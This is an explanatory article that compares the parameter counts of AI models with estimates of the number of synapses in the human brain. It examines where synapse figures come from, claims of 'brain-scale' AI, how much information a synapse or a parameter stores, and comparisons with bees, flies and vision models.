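# Comparing AI parameter counts with the synapses of the brain

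## What is being counted, and what has been called brain-scale?

Parameter count is the usual measure of the size of an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A parameter is a number inside the network that training adjusts, and the largest models with published sizes have between two and three trillion of them. People often compare parameter counts with the number of synapses in the human brain, which popular accounts put at about 100 trillion. Synapses are the junctions through which nerve cells affect one another. Chip companies have used the comparison to sell hardware, and journalists to convey how large a model is. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, uses it to argue that chatbots store knowledge in their connections more efficiently than people do, since they know more with about a hundredth as many connections. All of these uses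 require reliable counts of both parameters and synapses, and some reason to think that the two are alike.

### A network with eleven parameters

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other neurons. When the combined signal is strong enough, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, which reaches further neurons through synapses. The strength of a synapse is the size of the effect that the sending neuron has on the receiving one. Learning can change that strength.

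Artificial networks follow the same outline. Each unit, which engineers also call a neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with another number called a bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose a small network estimates the chance of rain from humidity, air pressure and cloud cover. The three readings feed two middle units, which feed one output unit. Each middle unit has three incoming weights, the output unit has two, and each of the three units has a bias, so the network has 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 parameters. If the readings are 1, 0 and 2, and one middle unit has weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.25 and a bias of −0.5, then its sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and it passes 0.5 to the output unit. Training compares the network's estimates with the weather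 on past days and adjusts each of the eleven parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

The synapse-parameter analogy treats each parameter as one synapse. The rain network would then have eleven synapses, or eight if the biases are left out because they belong to units and not to connections. In large models the biases are too few to matter. The comparison uses synapses instead of neurons because most of what a network learns is stored in its weights, and the number of weights grows faster than the number of units. Doubling every layer of the rain network, to six readings, four middle units and two outputs, raises the number of weights from 8 to 32.

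Companies have openly compared parameters to synapses. The chip maker Cerebras (2021) described parameters as "synapse equivalents". In People's Daily's *参数规模达2.8万亿，全球最大规模开源模型发布* (2026), a representative of the Beijing company Moonshot AI likened parameters to the neural connections in a human brain, and said that having nearly three trillion lets a model fit more knowledge into its "brain". A biological synapse is much more complicated than a weight, but even someone who fully accepts the analogy needs accurate counts.

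### Where the 100 trillion comes from

Nobody has counted the synapses in a human brain. The round figure of 100 trillion, or 10^14, comes from multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each. In *Neuroscience at Scale*, the neuroscientist Samuel Rose calls it a crude estimate, common in popular articles and teaching tools but rare in peer-reviewed journals.

Both factors are rough estimates. Rose puts the number of neurons closer to 86 billion, and the physical count behind modern figures, by Azevedo and colleagues, is consistent with anything from about 60 to 100 billion. The 1,000 is less reliable because it averages over cells that differ enormously. Rose notes that a neuron with a simple branching shape may form only a dozen synapses, while one with dense branches may form between 10,000 and 100,000. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, at the back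 of the head, which have only a handful of synapses each.

AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*, a reference page from a group that studies the future of AI, uses a better method. It starts with the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, where researchers have estimated synapse numbers by sampling thin slices of tissue. About 20 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each give 1.4 × 10^14 synapses for the neocortex alone, already more than the popular figure for the whole brain. AI Impacts then extends this to the whole brain in two ways. The neocortex makes up around 80% of the brain's volume, so if the number of synapses is proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex. The neocortex uses only about 44% of the brain's energy, so if the number is proportional to energy use instead, the whole brain has about 2.3 times as many. This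 gives a range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14.

That range is narrower than the evidence warrants. AI Impacts found no convincing figures for synaptic density outside the cortex, so it relied on volume and energy instead, and it had not examined the slice studies itself. Textbook figures for the cerebral cortex run from 60 trillion to 240 trillion. Some figures for the whole brain are higher, such as 700 trillion, but AI Impacts thinks that one probably comes from mistakenly applying the 7,000 synapses of a neocortical neuron to all 100 billion neurons. One widely repeated estimate gives a three-year-old about 10^15 synapses, several times the adult number.

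A newer measurement offers a rough check. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, detailed enough to show individual synapses. The team found about 150 million. AI Impacts cites a neocortical volume of 1,006.5 cubic centimetres, or about a million cubic millimetres. At that density, the whole neocortex would hold about 1.5 × 10^14 synapses, very close to the estimate from slices.

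The match is partly luck. The sample came from one spot in one person's brain, and synaptic density varies from region to region. The thousand cubic centimetres also include the white matter under the cortex, which is mostly wiring and has few synapses, so counting only grey matter would give a lower total. Still, two different methods give totals within a small factor of each other. A reasonable estimate from this evidence is 100 to 300 trillion synapses, which puts the familiar figure of 100 trillion at the low end.

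### The model side of the ledger

OpenAI's GPT-3, the 2020 language model whose successors ran the first ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters, or 0.175% of 10^14. GPT-3 is a dense model, so it uses all of them to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

Many of the largest recent models are mixtures of experts, in which parts of the network exist in many parallel versions, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes, its total parameters and the active parameters that it uses for any one token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. Mixtral has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them per token. If s is the number of parameters that every token uses and e is the size of one expert, summed over all the layers,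 then s + 8e = 47 and s + 2e = 13, in billions, so an expert has about 5.7 billion parameters and the shared part about 1.7 billion. The computer must keep all 47 billion in memory, but for each token it does only the arithmetic of a 13-billion-parameter model.

The biggest models with published sizes in 2026 take this much further. Moonshot AI's July announcement, *Kimi K3*, presents a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the active number as 104 billion, with each token using 16 of 896 experts. It was then the largest open model in the world by parameter count, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Alibaba (2026) followed in August with Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team,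 lists 512 experts, of which each token uses 11. Both companies have released the weights, so outsiders can check these sizes.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Total as a share of 100 trillion | Total as a share of 180–320 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.175% | 0.05–0.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 2.4% | 0.8–1.3% |
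| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2.8% | 0.9–1.6% |

Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but fewer active ones. The total is the more natural number to compare with the brain's synapse count, which also includes every synapse even though only some of the brain's neurons fire at any moment. The active count is a better measure of how much computation each token requires.

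OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so the figures in circulation are guesses of varying quality. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, estimates "trillions of parameters" for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable without giving a source. An August 2026 article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, repeats a rumour that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would have 10 trillion parameters. It also estimates 3 to 5 trillion for GPT-5.6 and nearly 8 trillion for Mythos 5. These numbers deserve little weight, because the same article gives Qwen 3.8 as 3.5 trillion, when Alibaba's own figure is 2.4 trillion, and at one point attributes Mythos to OpenAI. Even if the 10 trillion figure were right, it would be a tenth of the popular synapse count.

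### Three claims to brain scale

No company has disclosed a working model with anywhere near 100 trillion parameters, but the label "brain-scale" has been used for systems at or above that number since at least 2021.

On 24 August of that year Cerebras announced what it called "the world's first brain-scale AI solution". The company makes the largest computer chip in the world, a single piece of silicon the size of a whole wafer, and it claimed that one machine built around this chip could support a model of more than 120 trillion parameters. No chip can hold a model of that size, so the machine keeps the weights in a separate memory unit and streams them onto the chip to calculate each layer. During training, the corrections to the weights flow back to the memory. The largest version of the memory unit holds 2.4 petabytes, which is 20 bytes for each of 120 trillion parameters. The smallest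 version has the same ratio, with 4 terabytes for 200 billion parameters. The 120 trillion figure therefore describes how much the memory can hold. A weight by itself needs only two or four bytes, and the rest presumably leaves room for the running records kept on every weight during training.

In *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, Will Knight's article for WIRED that same month, chief executive Andrew Feldman said Cerebras had tested the system with "synthetic parameters", or stand-in numbers. The company had not trained anything of that size, and Feldman said "there is no model yet". Cerebras had not published any benchmark results either. The news site The Decoder reported that the company advertised a far lower maximum, 24 trillion parameters, for its next machine, the CS-3.

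The second claim, from China, came closer to actual training. In *BAGUALU*, Ma, He and colleagues (2022) described software for training very large models on a Sunway supercomputer with more than 37 million processor cores. Their abstract reports that the system can train models of 14.5 trillion parameters at over one exaflops, a billion billion arithmetic operations a second. It makes a weaker claim about models of 174 trillion parameters, which the system "has the capability to train" and which the researchers say rival the human brain in number of synapses. Tom's Hardware treated this capability as an accomplished fact in *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer*, with a line under the headline saying that Chinese scientists had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters. The abstract reports speed and capacity but gives no test score for a model of any size. Training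 a capable model requires a full run through an enormous body of text, which on such a machine is far more expensive than the few training steps needed to measure speed.

Even a model that has finished training can be weak for its size. In 2021 Alibaba trained M6, a model with 10 trillion parameters, in ten days on 512 graphics processors. TMTPost judges it weaker than today's small open models and says its ability did not match its parameter count. TMTPost is careless with numbers elsewhere, but this point holds for any network, because the parameter count measures how many numbers training can adjust, not how well training has adjusted them.

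The third claim was not based on an existing machine. In the WIRED article, Feldman also said, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that the model would not be ready for several years. A month later, an AI newsletter writer published a post based on the remark, headlined "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters". In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, written before the model came out, he describes what happened next and accepts part of the blame. His headline had dropped Feldman's "about", and his text had changed "several years" to "a few". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the figure at an online question session soon afterwards but asked the audience to keep the session private, and the newsletter writer waited until April 2022 to publish a correction. By the end of that year, when ChatGPT had just become famous, charts showing a small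 dot for GPT-3 beside a vast circle for GPT-4 were spreading across social media. Two such posts had five million views between them.

Altman called one of these charts "complete bullshit" when asked about it in an interview. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about a year and a half after Feldman's remark, without giving a parameter count. The following month, according to Fortune (2023), Altman argued for aiming at "rapidly increasing capability" rather than parameter counts, and was content for the improvement to come from fewer parameters or from several smaller models working together.

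## Does a synapse store and compute what a weight does?

Treating one synapse as equivalent to one parameter assumes that the two store similar amounts of learned information and perform similar computations on a signal. Even exact counts would not test these assumptions. Researchers have measured storage in both, at least roughly, but computation is harder to compare because the brain and a computer chip work so differently.

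### How many sizes a synapse can have

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so something with 16 distinguishable states can hold 4 bits. The number of bits a synapse can hold therefore depends on how many different strengths it can reliably take. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated this number from the anatomy of rat brains. Many excitatory synapses sit on a spine, a tiny bulb on a branch (a dendrite) of the receiving neuron, and the volume of the spine's head is a good guide to the synapse's strength. Using electron microscope images, the team reconstructed a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. The block contained 449 synapses, 287 of them on spines that lay wholly inside it.

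The key evidence came from pairs of synapses that one axon, the outgoing fibre of a neuron, occasionally forms on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals on either side, so they should end up the same size if learning sets strength precisely. In 17 pairs from three rats, the two synapses were nearly the same size, with a typical spread within a pair of 8.3% of the mean. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites were no more alike than spines picked at random.

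The spine heads varied in volume by a factor of 60. The researchers calculated how many sizes fit into that range if an ideal observer must tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. With a spread of 8.3%, each size must be about 17% larger than the last, and 26 steps of 17% cover a factor of 60. Choosing among 26 sizes takes log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits.

Later measurements mostly gave lower figures. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) sorted the spines into separate bins and found 24 sizes, worth 4.1 to 4.59 bits. The lower figure accounts for some sizes being more common than others. Because the spines came from the same block, this result checks the method but is hardly independent evidence. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports only 5 sizes, or 2 bits, in the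 dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. In *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, Karbowski and Urban (2023) pooled published measurements from several mammals, including humans, and got an average of 2 to 3 bits from spine volumes and areas. Spine length gave 4 to 5 bits, but length is a poor guide to strength, since Bartol and colleagues found that spine neck length did not match within pairs.

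The result hardest to reconcile with the 4.7-bit figure comes from mouse visual cortex. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022) examined 160 pairs of neurons, each joined by two synapses that were often far apart. Synapse size looked like the sum of a binary part, small or large, and a continuous part. The two synapses joining a pair tended to match in the binary part but not in the continuous part, which the team suspects is largely spontaneous fluctuation. If so, the size of such a synapse stores at most one bit from experience. But the two-state pattern disappeared when the team included synapses from other kinds of neurons, so it may not hold for the cortex in general.

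### What a parameter holds

Software often stores each parameter of a large model as a 16-bit number, but a network uses those bits inefficiently. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, compressed trained models to 8 bits per parameter without losing any stored knowledge. At 4 bits, the models lost almost two thirds of it. This suggests that a parameter needs roughly 4 to 8 bits of precision.

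Allen-Zhu and Li also measured how much a model had learned. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer, and trained language models on short biographies. Because they drew these details at random, they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities contains 16 bits, and the other four details together contain about 31. After training on each fact 1,000 times, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter, or roughly one person's details for every 24 parameters, not counting names.

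That figure assumes thorough training on clean data. It fell to 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only 100 times in training. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times dropped by a factor of 20. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity per parameter, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time. This supports counting total rather than active parameters when comparing storage.

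In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. The sequences contain no facts, grammar or other patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise them. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. The team measured memorisation by how much the model shortened a description of the data. As the dataset grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters would reach this limit after about 5,000 sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

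*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sums up these two studies as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data approach on a task with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. No one has run such a test on a model as large as GPT-3, so applying these figures to it assumes that they hold at a much larger scale.

### From counts to bits

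With 100 trillion synapses, the brain has about 570 synapses for every parameter of GPT-3. At 4.7 bits each, those synapses hold 4.7 × 10^14 bits, about 170 times the 2.8 × 10^12 bits that GPT-3 occupies at 16 bits per parameter. If each parameter holds 3.6 bits of learned content, GPT-3 holds 6.3 × 10^11 bits of it, and the ratio rises to about 750.

| Bits per synapse | Bits per parameter | Brain to GPT-3 | Brain to Kimi K3 |
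|---|---|---|---|
| Count only | Count only | 570 to 1 | 36 to 1 |
| 4.7 | 16 (as often stored) | 170 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 4.7 | 3.6 (learned content) | 750 to 1 | 47 to 1 |
| 2 (dentate gyrus) | 3.6 (learned content) | 320 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

Converting to bits changes the ratio by a factor of about three at most in these examples, which is no more than the uncertainty in the number of synapses. The third row favors the brain because the 4.7 bits describe how finely a synapse's strength can vary, which resembles the precision of a parameter, while the 3.6 bits describe how much a network learned per parameter. It might be fairer to compare the 4.7 bits with the 8 bits per parameter to which a network can be compressed without losing knowledge. That gives a ratio of 340 to 1 for GPT-3.

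A common way to estimate the brain's memory capacity is to multiply bits per synapse by the number of synapses. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, uses 4.7 bits and 0.1 to 1 quadrillion synapses to get 59 to 590 terabytes. This method assumes that each synapse stores information independently, so the estimate may be too high or too low. Synapses that store overlapping information hold less in total than the estimate implies. Groups of synapses can also carry information that no single synapse has. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* derives this effect for a simple mathematical model of memory.

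### Information in the wiring

A synapse can record more than its strength. In most artificial networks, an engineer decides which units connect, and training adjusts the weights. The brain also grows new synapses and removes old ones, so the existence of a connection between two particular neurons can store a memory.

Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron has 10,000 partners out of 100,000 cells it could have reached. The order of the partners does not matter, so the number of possible sets is "100,000 choose 10,000". Specifying one of these sets takes about 47,000 bits, or 4.7 bits for each of the 10,000 synapses. Naming each partner separately would take log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits per synapse, which overstates the information because it also records their order. The 4.7 bits for wiring happens to equal the figure for strength, so including it would double the brain's total to 9.4 bits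 per synapse and raise the ratio to GPT-3 from 750 to about 1,500.

The answer depends on how many cells we assume the neuron could connect to. If it could choose among only 20,000, its wiring would store 2 bits per synapse. Counting possible arrangements also gives an upper limit. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* derives similar limits from the number of possible weights and targets, and notes that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could reach them. A working brain has to retrieve the information through the firing of neurons.

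Some of the wiring also comes from genes and early development and doesn't reflect what an individual has learned, but the brain keeps rewiring in adulthood. In rodents, up to 15% of the spines in sensory cortex and about 5% of those in motor cortex turn over each day, according to *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference*. This turnover allows connections to be selected through learning, but a spine that vanishes within days cannot by itself hold a memory for years. The extra 4.7 bits are therefore possible storage, and how much of it the brain uses is unknown.

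An artificial network can encode wiring too, by setting the weights of missing connections to zero. A dense network would need 100,000 weights to represent the neuron in the example, and 90,000 of them would be zero. A parameter count includes those zeros, while a synapse count includes only the 10,000 connections that exist.

### What a synapse does with a signal

A weight multiplies its input by the same number every time. But when a pulse arrives at a synapse, the synapse may release a packet of chemical transmitter or nothing at all, and weak synapses fail most often.

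Bartol and colleagues calculated that if a synapse releases transmitter on one pulse in ten, the average takes about 1,300 pulses to settle to within 8.3%. At one pulse a second, that is nearly 22 minutes. A synapse with a 50% chance of release needs 145 pulses. The 4.7 bits are a property of the synapse's long-term size, so they can't be read from a single signal.

The strength of a synapse also changes with recent use. During a burst of pulses, a synapse with a low chance of release typically strengthens for a while, and one with a high chance soon weakens. These changes begin within milliseconds, while the growth or shrinkage of a spine can last for days or longer. Chemicals such as dopamine can further alter how a synapse responds and how readily learning changes it, and a single fixed number represents none of these changes.

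A unit in an artificial network adds up its inputs regardless of where they arrive. On a real dendrite, neighbouring inputs can reinforce one another, so two signals can have more effect close together than far apart. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, tried to measure how much this adds to a neuron's complexity. They fed many patterns of input to a detailed computer simulation of one large cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. A good match required a network of five to eight layers. When they removed NMDA receptors, which let nearby inputs reinforce one another, from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

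*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) reports that the deep network had about 1,000 units and hundreds of thousands of parameters. A typical neocortical neuron has about 7,000 synapses, so the network had dozens of parameters per synapse.

But the size of an imitation is only an upper bound on what the neuron's function requires. Training found one network that works, and a smaller one might exist. Imitating one kind of machinery with another also generally takes extra computation, even when the function is simple. A network built from the simple units described earlier needs many of them to multiply two inputs accurately, while a chip does it in one step. The brain also may not depend on every millisecond of a neuron's output. Most of those parameters would not need to be stored again for each neuron, because they describe how this type of cell works,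 which similar cells presumably share.

### Reused weights and fast chips

In other ways, a weight does more than a synapse. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognising images, slide a small grid of weights across a picture. Applying a 3 by 3 grid at every point of a 224 by 224 pixel image takes about 450,000 multiplications but only nine stored weights. The brain has no known way to apply the same synapse at different places in the visual field. To detect the same edge in 50,000 places, it needs separate synapses for each place and has to develop or train them separately.

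Transformers, the design behind today's language models, use the same weights to process every token in a text. A model that writes 50 tokens a second for one user applies each active weight 50 times a second. Data centres usually handle many requests in a batch, which lets the requests share each fetch of weights from memory, so the real rate is often much higher. The average neuron fires far less often, at 0.7 times a second by the figure that Olin-Ammentorp uses.

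This is why the number of stored values is a poor guide to the number of operations per second. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated the number of operations. One of its methods multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which each receives signals and the operations needed per signal. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 signal a second, and 1 to 100 operations per signal, this gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, but other methods in the report gave estimates as high as 10^21.

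One AI chip might match the brain in speed, but it would take hundreds to match its storage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that Nvidia's H100 chip can do around 10^15 useful operations a second under optimistic assumptions, which equals Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. The same chip has 80 gigabytes of main memory, about a seven-hundredth of Olin-Ammentorp's lowest estimate for the brain.

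### Too little, about right, or too much

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that one parameter is far too little to represent a synapse. They note that a synapse contains hundreds of proteins and comes in many varieties, and they think this complexity would be unnecessary if a single number could describe its function. They also object to counting only the signals that neurons send, because a neuron computes continuously while it is "deciding" whether to fire. They multiply earlier estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second by about 1,000 for the complexity of neurons and by 100 for this constant activity, which gives 10^20 to 10^21.

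The protein argument is weaker than it looks, because a synapse also has to build and repair itself, hold its strength steady and carry out its own learning. In an artificial network, separate training software does the learning and keeps the records it needs. The factor of 1,000 is also questionable. It comes from the thousand units in the imitation of one neuron, but the estimates it corrects already count each of the neuron's thousands of synapses separately. Comparing the imitation's parameters with the neuron's synapses gives a factor in the tens. The case that synapses compute more than weights do is still serious, because what synapses and dendrites do over time is richer than multiplication. That case has much less bearing on how many facts a brain can hold.

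For storage, one parameter per synapse is a reasonable first approximation. Measurements suggest that a synapse's strength can store roughly 2 to 4.7 bits, and language models have learned about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter in controlled experiments. The ranges may agree partly by chance, since they measure different things, but nothing in them suggests that a synapse holds a hundred times as much as a parameter. Including the information held in the brain's wiring might roughly double the amount per synapse.

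Others think a synapse should count as less than one parameter, because many synapses are redundant or barely trained. The brain's need for separate copies of the same visual feature supports this view, as does the mouse evidence that much of the variation in synapse size may be noise. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a network stores half as much per parameter when it sees each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. If the same is true of brains, this supports the view too, because a brain meets many facts only once or twice. But artificial networks also waste parameters, and the experimental figures of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter come from models that researchers deliberately filled to capacity. Discounting only the brain's count would require evidence that the brain wastes a larger share of its synapses than a model does of its parameters. Nobody has yet measured learned content per synapse as Morris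 and colleagues measured it per parameter.

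## Do matching counts predict matching abilities?

If a parameter can store about as much as a synapse, a network with as many parameters as a brain has synapses can store about as much as that brain. The two may still have very different abilities. Small animals are useful for checking this, because some existing models have about as many parameters as these animals have synapses. Researchers have also used synapse counts to predict how large a network must be to match people at a task, and one of these predictions is now old enough to test.

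### Bees and flies

A half-joking unit called beepower equates one bee with a billion parameters. By this measure, GPT-3 is equal to 175 bees, about the same as a hedgehog or a quail, and the human neocortex is equal to about 140,000. The billion covers only the bee's mushroom bodies and leaves out most of its brain. The mushroom bodies handle learning and memory, particularly for smells, and correspond loosely to the mammalian cortex. The unit's inventors multiplied 140,000 neurons by 7,000 synapses per neuron, taking the second figure from the human brain.

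*connectome*, a blog post from late 2024, likens a fruit fly to GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The post gives the fly 10^5 neurons and 10^8 connections and compares it with a model of 100 million parameters. The fly's numbers are the right order of magnitude. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the brain of one adult female and found 139,255 neurons with 54.5 million synapses between them. Their software detected about 130 million synapses in the whole brain, including those that did not link two of the mapped neurons. The post's figure for GPT-2 is close only to the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. The full version has 1.5 billion, or 12 to 28 times as many parameters as the fly has synapses, depending on which synapse count one uses.

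The fly map also gives reason to doubt the bee estimate, which assumes 7,000 synapses per neuron. The fly's 130 million synapses average only about 930 per neuron. At that rate, the bee's mushroom bodies would hold about 130 million synapses, and it would take more than 1,300 bees, instead of 175, to match GPT-3's parameter count.

Much of a fly's wiring isn't learned, either. Researchers compared the new map with an earlier one of part of another fly's brain and found that the number of cells of each type and the strong connections largely matched. Genes therefore seem to determine much of the wiring before the fly learns anything, whereas GPT-2's parameters started out random and were set by training. The mushroom bodies are a partial exception, since their connections vary considerably from fly to fly.

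A fly sees, smells, walks, flies, navigates over distances, courts other flies and forms long-term memories, while GPT-2 continues a piece of text. No test could be given to both, so calling them equivalent can only be a statement about size or computation. *connectome* also compares their computation. It estimates that the small GPT-2 needs about 300 billion operations to process 1,000 tokens, and that a fly's brain could perform about 200 billion a second on its tiny energy supply. But the second figure is the physical limit for any device using that much energy. Carlsmith's method, which multiplies the number of synapses by signals per second and operations per signal, gives a fly somewhere between 13 million and 13 billion operations a second.

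The blog's 2025 follow-up, *efficiency*, uses the same equivalence to conclude that training GPT-4 was roughly 200,000 times less energy-efficient than running a human brain for 25 years. The energy figures alone give a factor of 2,000. The remaining factor of 100 comes from assuming that the brain is about 100 times the size of GPT-4, although OpenAI has never published the model's size. The calculation doesn't measure what either the brain or the model can do.

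When a model does only a fraction of the brain's jobs, it is better to compare it with the part of the brain that does similar work. The two classic language areas, Broca's and Wernicke's, take up perhaps 6% of the human cortex, which would be about 8 trillion of the neocortex's 140 trillion synapses. That is three times the parameter count of Kimi K3. The auditory cortex takes up about 7%, or 10 trillion synapses, yet OpenAI's Whisper transcribes speech with close to human accuracy using about 1.5 billion parameters, over 6,000 times fewer. Neither ratio means much by itself, because the auditory cortex does more than transcribe and language draws on much more than two areas. But the ratios differ so much that they suggest no fixed number of synapses is equivalent to one parameter.

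### A bee and a network on similar tasks

A fairer comparison would give an animal and a network the same problem. In 2021 Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, approximated this by pairing two published experiments on learning to recognise images from very few examples.

In the 2004 bee experiment, each bee flew into a maze and saw a sample picture, then chose among four pictures in another chamber. Landing at the right one earned sugar water. During three days of training, with about 80 rewarded visits per bee, the right choice was an exact copy of the sample. The researchers then tested the bees with new pictures, where the right choice was a different picture from the same category as the sample, such as landscapes or star-shaped flowers. The bees had not been trained to sort pictures into categories, but they chose correctly about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

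The network, from 2019, was given one labelled example of each of five categories and then classified a new image. It was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shor estimates that the bees' score would correspond to about 55% with five options. The images were similarly coarse, about 20 by 20 pixels as the bees saw them and 32 by 32 for the network.

The network did somewhat better. Networks of its design have roughly 10 million parameters, about a hundredth of the billion synapses that Shor attributes to the whole bee brain. Shor compared computation rather than counts, and estimated that the bee used 20 billion operations per image and the network 20 million. That thousandfold gap is very uncertain. The bee estimate assumes that a bee takes five seconds to decide, and three quarters of it comes from an allowance for each neuron's "decision" to fire, which doesn't depend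 on the number of synapses.

The comparison is also unfair to the bee, whose brain does much more than classify pictures. In the comments on Shor's post, *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge depth, and may sometimes recognise the right picture but fly elsewhere. Shor had naively estimated from the gap that an AI system able to transform society would need about a thousandth of the computation of a human brain. Shah guessed a twentieth, because such a system would need much broader abilities than an image classifier.

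Some of a bee's ability may come from the way it moves rather than from its synapses. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a digital model of a bee's brain in which movements of the body, head and eyes produce clearer signals. A bee that can look at a pattern from well-chosen angles has an easier problem than a network that receives a still image, and may need fewer neurons to solve it.

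### Hinton's trillion parameters for vision

Around 2009, Geoffrey Hinton used the synapse-parameter analogy to make a forecast in a talk at Microsoft Research, *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*. According to the abstract, the human system for recognising objects has about a trillion synapses, and computer vision would probably need a similar number of parameters to be competitive. Hinton's own two networks each had about 100 million parameters, a ten-thousandth of that number. The abstract is undated, but it mentions recent work on a collection of tiny web images, which appears to be the work reported in Krizhevsky's *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (2009).

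ImageNet became the usual benchmark for object recognition. A system sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. A trained human annotator got 5.1% wrong. In 2015, Microsoft researchers got about 4.5% wrong with ResNet-152, a network with about 60 million parameters, and 3.6% wrong by combining six networks. ResNet-152 had fewer parameters than the networks in Hinton's talk, and about 17,000 times fewer than the forecast.

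Hinton could reply that ImageNet is a narrow test. The human score came from one person, who had to tell apart more than a hundred breeds of dog, so it partly measured specialist knowledge. Networks that did well on ImageNet did much worse on photographs of ordinary objects taken from unusual angles. But broader systems haven't needed a trillion parameters either. Meta's DINOv3, a strong general-purpose vision model from 2025, has about 7 billion. It learned from 1.7 billion unlabelled images, which better fits another part of Hinton's forecast, that networks would need to learn useful features from images without labels, as the cortex does. ResNet-152, however, succeeded by learning from over a million labelled photographs.

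The forecast was probably too high partly because a convolutional network like ResNet-152 reuses its weights across the whole image, while the brain needs separate synapses for each location. If, for illustration, the brain repeats each visual feature in 1,000 locations, a trillion synapses hold only a billion distinct values, which is between the parameter counts of ResNet-152 and DINOv3.

### How many parameters are enough, and how many are necessary?

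Some researchers still use synapse counts to estimate how many parameters a model needs. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, propose building trained networks directly into physical materials. In one design, the fine internal structure of a block of glass encodes the parameters, and light performs the calculation as it passes through. Such devices might run models far larger than today's. One reason the researchers give for wanting them is that the human brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, and its neurons behave in much more complex ways than artificial ones. Human-level intelligence may therefore require 10^15 parameters, or perhaps even 10^18 or 10^21.

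If they are right, ordinary computers will struggle to run future AI. At one byte each, 10^18 parameters take up a billion gigabytes, and reading them once at a trillion bits a second takes about 90 days. But Wright and colleagues say they don't know whether future AI will need models this large, and most of their proposal would be useful either way, since the same hardware could make today's models cheaper to run.

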